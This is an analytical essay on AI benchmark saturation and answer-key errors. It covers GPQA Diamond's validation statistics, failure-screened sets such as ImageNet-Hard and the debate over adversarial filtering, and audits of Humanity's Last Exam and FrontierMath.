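Suppose a chemist writes a question about a reaction and marks B as correct. The first expert chooses B. The second chooses D, but realises after reading the chemist's explanation that she overlooked a side reaction. One outsider arrives at B after 40 minutes of searching, while the other two choose A and C. This question goes into Diamond. It would have been excluded if another outsider had chosen B, or if the second expert still thought D was correct.

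The experts' agreement is meant to ensure that the answer key is correct, and the outsiders' failure that nobody can simply look the answer up. Both checks rest on very few people. Suppose writers mark the wrong answer on 5 percent of their questions, and each expert agrees with a correct key 65 percent of the time. If each expert makes the writer's mistake on 30 percent of the wrongly marked questions, only about 1 percent of the surviving keys will be wrong. But if the experts share the writer's mistakes 65 percent of the time, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbooks, the rule removes correct and incorrect keys at the same rate, and 5 percent of the survivors will still be wrong. The allowance for recognised mistakes adds to the risk, since an expert who has read the writer's explanation is no longer an independent check on it.

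As for the outsiders, a question that half of all such people could answer has an even chance of passing.

Selecting questions by people's answers also distorts those people's scores. Suppose every expert had a 65 percent chance of answering each question correctly and every outsider had a 34 percent chance, so that no question was harder than another. Without the allowance, the experts would score 100 percent on the selected questions because only questions they answered correctly would be kept. The outsiders would score about 20 percent, which is worse than guessing. New experts and outsiders would score about 65 and 34 percent on the same questions. Real questions do differ in difficulty, so part of the gap on Diamond is genuine, but measuring how much requires testing people who took no part in the selection. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the testing company Artificial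 Analysis, lists 65 and 34 percent beside the model scores, but those figures can't be used for this because they describe the larger collection, not the 198 Diamond questions.

A critic writing in From the New World has a different complaint, that a test built on the failures of people from other fields measures narrow expertise and not reasoning. The complaint has some merit, but reasoning clearly helps. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 64.9 percent on 194 Diamond questions with reasoning off and 88.1 percent with medium effort. But Jev, a model that picks an option without writing any reasoning, got 78.3 percent of the full set right from the questions alone.

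### From 39 to 96 percent

The dates in this table are the models' release dates, except for GPT-4, whose score dates from the release of GPQA itself.

| Model | Date | Diamond score, percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 39 | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47 | Epoch AI |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60 | Epoch AI |
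| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87 | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7 | Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5 | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3 | Artificial Analysis |

Gemini 3 Pro is the earliest model above 90 percent on the list kept by Vals AI, another testing company, so models took about two years to reach that score. The table combines results from three testers and one research paper, which is acceptable because the differences between scores are so large. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared developers' own Diamond scores with its independent runs and found that most were close. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer reported 86.4 percent and Epoch measured 84.8 percent, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

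An error of that size matters much more when scores are near the top of the scale. By September 2026, Vals AI had 26 models between 90.2 and 95.5 percent, a range of between ten and eleven questions. The first and twenty-sixth models are just over two standard errors apart, calculated as in the earlier examples, and most of the models in between are indistinguishable. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

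Test settings can easily change scores by more than gaps like these. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run that limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tops Vals AI's list, got only 82 of the 198 questions right in that run. The limit cut off many of its answers, and 103 responses contained no readable choice.

The questions have been public since 2023, so models may simply remember them. *VeRA* (2026) rewrote the 198 questions into 871 variants and tested 16 models on both versions. The models averaged 79.3 percent on the originals and 79.4 percent on the variants, so the scores don't seem to depend on exact wording. This is limited evidence, though, because language models validated the variants' answers, and *VeRA* itself does not use the comparison to test for familiarity with the questions.

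### The questions that models still miss

A model that scores 96.3 percent misses about seven questions. How to interpret the remaining 3.7 percent depends on whether the model or the answer key is wrong on those questions.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates in a relevant field, review all 198 questions. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the original writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had also expressed doubt before the question entered Diamond. The new experts worked from solutions based on the writers' explanations, which may have led them to accept some other faulty answer keys.

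If all seven answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5 percent, which is almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. But Astra may have missed different questions, and the question's writer may be right even when another expert disagrees.

Another approach is to look for questions on which better models do worse. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models and fitted two curves to each question. On the first curve, an extremely strong model always agrees with the answer key, and on the second it never does. The second curve fitted better on six of the 165 Diamond questions they analysed. Across all the benchmarks in the study, this pattern was a good sign of a wrong key. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and classified 95 percent as mislabelled, leaving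 aside matters of taste.

Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check Diamond's answer keys, so they assumed the keys were all correct. They suggest that on these six questions weak models guess at random while stronger ones converge on a well-made distractor. A wrong key would produce the same pattern of answers. Specialists could reasonably differ on two of the six, which ask for the best next step and the most common sources of error. But others, such as one about the product of a chemical reaction, should have a single correct answer.

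Wang and colleagues found only two Diamond questions on which all seven of their main models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. They checked one of these by hand, and its key is probably wrong. They also checked two other questions by hand. One is ambiguous, and the other lists the same wrong option twice, a careless error that does not necessarily make the key wrong.

Their results also suggest that most misses a little below the ceiling don't come from wrong answer keys. The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, missed 13 of the 197 questions it completed. On at least 11 of those, the seven models did not all agree on an alternative, which looks more like ordinary error, or perhaps ambiguity, than a plainly wrong key. At 96 percent, there are too few misses to draw the same conclusion. Somebody would have to give the questions that the best models repeatedly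 miss to new experts who haven't seen the key.

### Epoch AI's case for a new recipe

Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond as one of the first two benchmarks for its public results hub, but by May 2026 it considered GPQA "clearly saturated". Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the problem extends beyond GPQA. Reasoning benchmarks have traditionally used text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that take people a few hours at most, and that human experts do better than models. According to the essay, tasks that meet all four conditions have run out in science, mathematics and coding, and designers should give up at least one of the conditions.

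Moving beyond text-only questions is probably the easiest way to keep a benchmark challenging. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models at which step in the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40 percent on a task that seems to take people well under half an hour. For longer tasks, the essay suggests a series of card games in which the player must improve from one game to the next, or very large software projects.

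Designers who give up easy grading can use judges from fields where people already evaluate each other's work. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and a law review or a short-story contest could do something similar. Designers can also test beyond what experts can do. They could pose unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, or ask for the fastest possible program, where a model can score above the best human result.

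Epoch AI accepts that such tests take more time and money. They also may not stay difficult for long. The essay mentions the ARC-AGI puzzles as a possible example of the visual kind, and within four months of the essay's publication, GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. Human judges also disagree with one another, a problem that a test with an answer key avoids. A set of unsolved problems can have a severe floor effect. Epoch AI reasonably responds that each such problem is a valuable case study, but a case study serves a different purpose from a ranking.

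### What expert-written questions still offer

Epoch AI points out near the end of its essay that a model's failure on a long practical task doesn't by itself reveal the cause. The model may have misread a file, lost track of the plan, or been unable to reason through one of the steps. The best reply to Epoch AI starts from this point, because short questions with known answers can test reasoning separately.

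Such questions can also become informative again under different conditions. When Wang and colleagues stopped their seven models after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made them answer, average accuracy on Diamond was 72.9 percent, compared with 88.3 percent when the models could finish. The cutoff works much like QuALITY's 45-second limit, but applies to models. It can be used to measure how much each model depends on long reasoning, since scores under the cutoff are well below the maximum. It can't be used to tell which model is best at full effort.

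Another possibility is to remove the four options, which prevents a model from working backwards from them but adds grading work. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), people made 792 judgements to grade free-form answers from four models to all 198 questions.

Researchers also use the questions to study supervision. Recchia and colleagues kept the 191 questions they considered reliable and paired each with a correct solution and a deliberately flawed one, in which experts had marked the first wrong step. They asked the experts to make the errors subtle enough to fool someone from outside the field, even with time to search the web. A model that knows the answer can tell that such a solution is wrong, but it still has to find the error. Other researchers plant hints in the questions to study what models disclose about their reasoning, as *Lie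 to Me* (2026) does with all 198 questions.

None of this makes Diamond useful again for ranking the leading models in the ordinary way. Designers could write harder questions by the same method, but expert disagreement would then probably limit how many they could keep. If two experts each agree with a correct key 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both agree with it on about 42 percent of the questions. At 40 percent each, both agree on only 16 percent, and the designers must discard about five good questions for every one they keep. The answer key also becomes less reliable, because experts who often miss the right answer are less able to tell a hard question from one with a wrong key.

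## ImageNet-Hard: what is left after keeping only the items models fail

Writing questions with experts, as GPQA did, is slow. A failure screen can make a saturated test difficult again with little work beyond running the models. It keeps only the items that one or more chosen models get wrong. KAIO used this method, and Humanity's Last Exam applied it to questions from specialists.

Screening for items that models fail keeps mislabelled items along with the hard ones, and the mislabelled share grows as models improve. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and that a model misses 27 of those 30 and 2 percent of the other 970. The screen then keeps 46 items, 59 percent of them mislabelled. If a better model misses the same 27 but only half a percent of the correctly labelled items, the screen keeps 32 items, 84 percent of them mislabelled. Failure screens are most tempting when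 models are close to the ceiling, which is also when label errors make up the largest share of the items kept.

Taesiri and colleagues released ImageNet-Hard in 2023. They took images from similar photograph collections and from ImageNet itself, a large collection in which each photograph is labelled with one of 1,000 classes, such as a breed of dog or a kind of mushroom. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, on 324 crops of each image, using 36 zoom levels and nine positions. They kept an image only if CLIP got every crop wrong. After some cleaning by hand, 10,980 images remained.

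### Counting wrong labels among the survivors

Measuring how many of the surviving items have wrong labels requires a set of items whose true labels are known. ImageNet is unusually suitable because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. In the first project, ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. In the second, ReImageNet, annotators labelled the images from scratch, drawing a box around every noticeable object.

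Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 482 failure screens on these images. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet and counted a label as wrong if nothing in the image belonged to the labelled class. By that standard, 11.1 percent of ImageNet's original labels are wrong. With ReaL, the figure is 15.7 percent, and the two projects agree on 86 percent of the images.

The study used 103 image classifiers. Guo built the 482 screens from 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet's own labels, and reserved most of the others to test the conclusions. The screens differed in how many models had to fail on an image and how many views of it each model got. The strictest screen, which required all 66 models to fail, kept 1,892 images. Of those with a clear annotation, 61 percent had wrong labels.

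The relation between the strictness of a screen and its error rate takes only a few lines to derive. Let π be the share of mislabelled images in the pool, f the share of all images that survive the screen, and c the share of mislabelled images that survive it. Out of N images, πN are mislabelled, and cπN of those survive. There are fN survivors altogether, so the error rate among them is

θ = cπN / fN = πc / f

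The error rate rises whenever c is larger than f, meaning that mislabelled images survive more often than images in general. For the strictest screen, f is 3.75 percent, π is 11.1 percent and θ is 61 percent. Solving for c gives

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

so about 21 percent of the mislabelled images survive. The same calculation for correctly labelled images is (1 − θ)f / (1 − π), or about 1.6 percent. A mislabelled image is therefore about 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. The last two columns of this table come from the same formula.

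| Screen, applied to ImageNet's validation images | Images that survive, percent | Survivors with wrong labels, percent | Mislabelled images that survive, percent | Correctly labelled images that survive, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 11.1 | 100 | 100 |
| One standard model fails | 23.5 | 28 | 59 | 19 |
| Four models fail | 10.8 | 41 | 40 | 7 |
| CLIP fails all 324 crops | 3.3 | 54 | 16 | 1.7 |
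| All 66 models fail | 3.8 | 61 | 21 | 1.6 |

Most of the correctly labelled survivors are also not what a designer would want. Another 26 percent of the images that survive the strictest screen have a correct label but contain several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different object in the picture. In 71 percent of the survivors, at least one of the 66 models named something that is in the picture. Only 11 percent show a single, correctly labelled object that no model recognised.

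Guo also ranked all the images by the models' confidence in the official label, a common way to search for label errors. Among the lowest-ranked images, equal in number to the survivors, 58 percent were mislabelled and 77 percent were also survivors. A strict failure screen is thus about as good at finding wrong labels as a method designed to find them, but the benchmark designer keeps the mislabelled images as test items.

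### How the error rate grows

Each time the designer halves the share of surviving items, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of 1.34 if the halving comes from adding models, and 1.49 if it comes from giving one model more views. Going from one failing model to all 66 cuts the survivors from 23.5 to 3.75 percent, or about 2.6 halvings. Multiplying the starting 28 percent of wrong labels by 1.34 that many times gives about 60 percent, close to the 61 percent Guo measured.

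The growth is slower, at 1.24 per halving, when the designer adds zoomed crops, as in ImageNet-Hard. With 324 attempts, a model will sometimes produce an image's assigned label even when that label is wrong, presumably because some crop shows an object that resembles the labelled class.

Guo fitted a curve to this pattern and tested it on screens built from other models. For 22 models that match images with text, and for 14 trained on up to billions of images, the predicted error rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Guo also applied the screens from two published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images. For ImageNet-D, which required four models to fail, the predicted error rate was 41.5 percent and the measured rate was 41.4 percent. For ImageNet-Hard, the predicted rate was 47.3 percent and the measured rate was 53.6 percent.

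These tests used new models but the same photographs, and the curve's predictions were less accurate on other photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 images that researchers collected later using ImageNet's original procedure. Of its images that all 66 models got wrong, 67 percent were mislabelled, whereas the curve predicted 46 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only 0.8 percent of the labels are wrong. One of the strictest screens kept 13 images, and seven of them were mislabelled.

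The CIFAR-10 result probably occurs because models there almost never miss a correctly labelled image, as in the invented example above. On ImageNet, too, the share of mistakes due to wrong labels rises as models improve, from 18 percent for AlexNet, the weakest of the 66 models, to 42 percent for the most accurate. A designer who repeats an old screen with a current model should therefore expect a larger share of label errors.

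### What correcting ImageNet-Hard changes

Taesiri and colleagues also removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, so replaying a screen doesn't show how clean the released benchmark is. They estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo matched about half of ImageNet-Hard to the original ImageNet photographs and looked up what ReImageNet's annotators had found in them. For 32 percent of the 5,464 images with a clear annotation, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. One volunteer labelled a sample of the other half, which includes sketches and photographs of objects in odd positions, and found that 41 percent of its labels were wrong.

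Correcting a third of the labels barely changed the scores. Guo rescored the models on the 4,767 images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only classes that appear in the image. The best model's score rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true change could be zero.

The total changes little because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The model gained credit on about 440 images, 26 percent of those it had got wrong under the original labels, but lost credit on about 400, 13 percent of those it had got right. It had agreed with the wrong label on those 400 images, probably because it learned from training images with similar mistakes. A more generous method, which adds the correct classes but still accepts the original labels, raises the score by eight points because it takes no credit away.

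The rankings also changed little under the strict scoring, and none of the top ten models moved by more than two places. ImageNet-Hard's wrong labels therefore matter far less for comparing models than for studying why they fail. About half of the best model's original errors are on images where none of the accepted answers is correct, so a researcher who looked through those errors for the model's weaknesses would often be looking at the annotators' mistakes.

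Comparisons between kinds of model can be more sensitive to the labels. With the original labels, the 22 image-text models scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet scores would predict, but with corrected labels they scored 2.1 points higher. That reversal depends partly on corrections by two AI judges. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the shortfall only shrank, from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

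### Benchmarks whose survivors people checked

ImageNet-A also consists of images that models failed on. Its makers collected photographs from the web, kept those that two versions of a standard classifier got wrong, and had people select the clear images of a single object. Guo's volunteer tried to label 200 of the released images and could decide on about 140. Of those, 10 percent had wrong labels, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. The true share among the 200 could be as high as 37 percent if the undecided images were all mislabelled.

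The automatic part of the screen would probably not have produced such a clean set. When Guo applied one version of it to ImageNet's own images, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5 to 24.1 percent. This is well below the 60.4 percent that the curve predicts, because ImageNet-A allows only 200 of the 1,000 classes as answers. A model can no longer confuse a labelled class with one of the other 800. Fewer images pass, so the screen looks stricter, but those that pass are hardly more likely to have wrong labels.

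AdVQA is a set of questions that people wrote about photographs to fool a model. Ordinary questions about photographs are often ambiguous. In VQA v2, an older set, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. In a large sample, 19 percent of all questions had disputed answers, compared with 66 percent of the questions that six models all failed. One such question was why an animal's stripe is the way it is. Only one person gave the official answer, "photoshop".

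Guo expected AdVQA to contain more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it had fewer, 10.5 percent compared with 19.2 percent. This is probably because AdVQA's creators had two more people check whether each question could be answered from the image, added a third if those two disagreed, and kept the question only if at least two said it could. Guo proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and AdVQA also uses different photographs, so the checking may not account for the whole difference.

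The checkers have to be good at the task. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, jointly flagged only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer found in ImageNet-A. Human scores also depend on how researchers test people. MMVP, another benchmark built from model failures, came with a human score of 95.7 percent. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 82.5 percent on a sample of MMVP's questions, although people saw the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. The two studies used different formats, but a designer who uses a high human score to show that the remaining questions are fair should describe the test conditions.

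Guo also tested what remains of ImageNet after screening the images and then keeping only those that, according to both relabelling projects, show only the labelled object. This table gives the average accuracies of 36 models that were not used in the screening. The same models average 79 percent on the full validation set.

| Models that must fail, out of 66 | Survivors | Wrong labels, percent | Confirmed images | Accuracy on all survivors, percent | Accuracy on confirmed images, percent |
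|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 | 7,303 | 38 | 694 | 28 | 50 |
| At least 50 | 5,735 | 42 | 444 | 22 | 44 |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61 | 41 | 7 | 25 |

The method works, since the confirmed images are still hard, but it is very wasteful. The strictest screen leaves 41 usable images out of 50,000, fewer than KAIO's 44 problems. The mildest of the three leaves 694, and the average model gets half of them right, the accuracy at which questions are most informative about a model's ability. A designer who has to pay people to check the remaining images gets more for the money from a mild screen than from a strict one.

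### The older argument about adversarial filtering

Language researchers had argued about failure screens, usually called adversarial filtering, for years before Guo's study. Much of the argument concerned natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models did well on these tests partly through shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from the second sentence alone.

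AFLite, introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), removes items that such shortcuts can solve. It needs less compute than an earlier version of the method, which retrained a model in every round. AFLite first trains a model on a small part of the data and uses it to turn every other item into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly splits these items at random, trains simple classifiers on one part and has them predict the labels of the rest. Items whose labels the classifiers usually predict correctly count as easy. AFLite deletes the easiest ones and repeats the splitting and training until few easy items remain or the set reaches a minimum size.

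*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) argues for filtering with AFLite. On SNLI, a well-known inference test, filtering reduced a leading model's accuracy from 92 to 62 percent, while people still did well. Models trained on the filtered data did better on several other tests where shortcuts fail, even though the filtered set was only a third as large as the original. On one kind of trick question, accuracy rose from 28 to 46 percent. This is good evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts from training data, but the filtered data may still not be a fair test.

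Le Bras and colleagues also found some evidence that AFLite removes wrong labels rather than concentrating them. They created artificial data, added a misleading clue to most of it, and flipped some of the labels. AFLite deleted most of the flipped items. However, the flipped items all carried the clue, which probably made their labels easy to predict. The label on a mislabelled photograph is usually hard to predict, because the image suggests a different one.

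In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite only to test data, using 18 different models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters produced harder tests for almost every model. On MNLI, a broader inference test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after the strongest filter, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

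The filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking on the test it had helped to select, and it never rose. The effect is extreme on ImageNet-Hard. CLIP, which was used to select the images, ranks last of Guo's 103 models, below even AlexNet, although on ordinary ImageNet CLIP scores 75.5 percent and AlexNet 56.5 percent.

The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the scores may be so close to chance that small random differences decide the order. The second would be an ordinary floor effect, which a designer could avoid by filtering less.

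Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the items on which the original five annotators had disagreed. They couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Guo's later results suggest that wrong labels can account for a large share of such items, at least for images.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to the whole approach of keeping only the items models fail. Their first objection, close to one shash42 later raised, was that a filtered test favours models that differ from the filter, even if they are no better, because filtering removes the items that would reveal their new mistakes. Phang and colleagues, who included Bowman, found that the weakest models scored slightly higher on three of their four tests as the filters got stronger, which fits this objection.

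The second objection is that filtering removes whole skills from a test. If the model used to filter an arithmetic test is good at addition, nearly all the addition problems are deleted, and a later model that can't add may still get a high score. Bowman and Dahl would prefer tests that cover the full task, with reliable labels and either much harder or many more items. Such tests can become very expensive near the ceiling because, by their estimate, detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80 to 81.

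The best-known defence of building tests from items that models fail is by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Dynabench* describes a website where people write examples to fool a model. They argue that a model's worst case matters more than its average one if people will rely on it in critical systems. They require other people to confirm that each successful example is valid, and collect new examples in rounds as models improve. The approach grew out of Adversarial NLI, an inference test with three such rounds. Models that scored above 90 percent on SNLI couldn't get past 50 percent on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI.

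AdVQA suggests that human confirmation is a good way to deal with wrong labels. To avoid unfairness to one model, Kiela and colleagues proposed using several models with different designs at once. The differences in design matter, because the later rounds of Adversarial NLI used several models, but all were versions of RoBERTa-Large, which Phang and colleagues found scored well below random guessing on those rounds.

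Neither remedy restores the skills that screening removed from the test. Asking people to write the examples may even narrow the test further, because writers can settle on a few tricks that work, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). The simplest solution is to report the score on the full test next to the score on the hard items. Bowman and Dahl suggest a similar approach, using an ordinary benchmark regularly and holding occasional competitions to find examples that fool each system.

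### Text benchmarks and DeonticBench

The evidence about text benchmarks is more scattered for now, though Guo has a companion paper on their answer keys in preparation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and manually checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. Two of the 73 answers in the key were wrong. The other questions that nearly every model missed were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

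*From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, and describes three of them. One refers to a missing figure, and another has a garbled correct option. In the third, every model chooses to assess the patient and call for help, while the answer key says to check the pulse. The models agree with one another on all three, which is a reason to suspect the questions, but no clinician has reviewed them. Expert review often confirms such suspicions. Truong et al., in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions with unusual patterns of model answers in nine benchmarks, and experts found problems in up to 84 percent of the flagged questions.

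*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) used both model failures and human review from the start to select its hard tasks. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks in which a model applies written rules to a case, such as working out someone's federal tax or an airline passenger's baggage fee. Three models, o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted every task twice by writing a short program. A task counted as potentially hard if any of the six attempts failed. People then repeatedly reviewed these tasks and removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. Some of the remaining tasks went back into the training data, and 251 became the hard set.

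This is a much milder screen than ImageNet-Hard's. Even a model with a 90 percent chance of success on every attempt would fail 47 percent of the tasks at least once in six tries. By Guo's reasoning, a mild screen should collect fewer wrong labels, though it leaves people with more to review. As another safeguard, the designers kept a task only if o3 could write, within two attempts, a program whose output matched the answer key, which should remove some of the tasks with impossible answers.

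In four of the five subject areas, the reference programs for the hard tasks are longer than average, so these tasks are probably more complex. On the tax calculations, the best of eight general-purpose models scored 44.4 percent. On the baggage tasks, o3 scored 18.5 percent without worked examples in its instructions and 90.8 percent with them, so these tasks are hard only under some conditions.

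Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 did better than the newer GPT-5.2 in four of the five areas, and conclude that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily help with these tasks. The selection may partly explain this result. GPT-5.2 helped select the hard set and GPT-5.1 did not, so we should expect GPT-5.2 to be at some disadvantage. That disadvantage can't be large for every filtering model, since o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also filtered tasks and had some of the best scores. The result may also be partly due to chance, because each area has only 28 to 80 hard tasks.

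The other result concerns 78 yes-or-no questions about state housing law. When the eight models answered without writing a program, they scored between 17 and 32 on a scale where random guessing would give about 50, or somewhat less if one answer is much more common. Models that had no part in the screen did as badly as those that did. The legal texts for these questions are much shorter than in the full housing set, so length does not explain the difficulty. The questions may mislead every model in the same way, or some of the answers in the key may be wrong. An independent lawyer could find out which by answering the questions without seeing the key.

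## Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified: errors found among hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used questions that models had failed and specialists had reviewed. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and other people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The subjects range from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

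### How wrong answers could get into Humanity's Last Exam

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on six current models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, or on four if it included an image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The earliest version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 3,000 questions, but the current public set has 2,500.

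The reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields, improved questions in a first round and chose among them in a second. They did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many questions that need graduate-level expertise take longer than that to solve, so the answer key depended heavily on the contributors being right.

The failure screen made this riskier, because models also appear to fail when the answer key is wrong. As an invented example, if contributors had the wrong answer in 5 percent of their attempts, and the models all failed 90 percent of those attempts and 15 percent of the others, about 19 percent of attempts would pass the screen. That is close to the actual 13,000 out of 70,000, and 24 percent of the questions that reached the reviewers would have wrong answers. Many of the surviving answers could therefore be wrong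 even if contributors were not careless.

GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent on the finished test and o1 scored 8.0 percent. Both models were used to screen the questions, so o1's score mostly reflects chance correct answers on a second attempt. The best early result was 13.4 percent on the text-only questions, by o3-mini, which was not used in the screening. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, and thought models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025.

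By September 2026, leading models were past that mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists HLE scores of 57.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. With 2,500 questions, the standard error of this 7.8-point difference is about 1.4 points, so HLE can still separate the two models.

### Two audits of the biology and chemistry answers

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes in HLE's answer key while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. The company then audited all 321 text-only questions in those subjects, using one of its agents and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. For the other 20 percent, whether the answer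 was correct depended on interpretation.

*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post about the audit, quotes FutureHouse's estimate that 29 percent of these answers are wrong, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the benchmark's incentives, since contributors earned money and credit for questions that models failed, and models easily fail a question when its listed answer is wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

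In September 2025, an update to the forum post noted that the organisers had responded in a revised version of their paper. They had already run two audits of 200 questions each, in which experts from American research universities reviewed the questions and the contributors could reply to objections. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with the kinds of flaws it had revealed. From the second, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answer key. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18 percent.

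Phan and colleagues argue that a single reviewer is not enough. On the biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate rises from 18 to 25 percent if a single expert's dissent can flag a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that resolved the question. Some questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm.

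These are good reasons to think that 29 percent is too high, but the organisers' procedure could produce an estimate that is too low. Contributors have a stake in their questions and may persuade a reviewer who knows less about a narrow topic. The true rate for biology and chemistry could lie between the two estimates or somewhat outside them. Even the lower overall figure of 15.4 percent matters a great deal for a test on which models score 65 percent.

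The organisers also paid people to report errors after the release and removed questions that a quick web search could answer. They plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling, meant to replace the original when models approach its ceiling. Scores on different versions won't be directly comparable unless somebody runs the same model on both.

### FrontierMath's corrected answer key

Epoch AI had mathematicians write FrontierMath's problems from scratch. For each problem, a model submits short code that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program checks it against the key. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4, an expansion set, contains research-level problems. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that the leading models solved less than 2 percent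 of FrontierMath when it appeared in November 2024.

FrontierMath's grading program can check whether a model's answer matches the key, but not whether the key is right. Epoch AI says that other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20 problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10 percent as a conservative estimate of the error rate. By then, models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that another 20 percent were probably out of their reach.

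The actual error rate was much higher. In a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026, the institute reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
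| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42 percent of the original 350, so many of the problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 may have been faulty rather than too hard.

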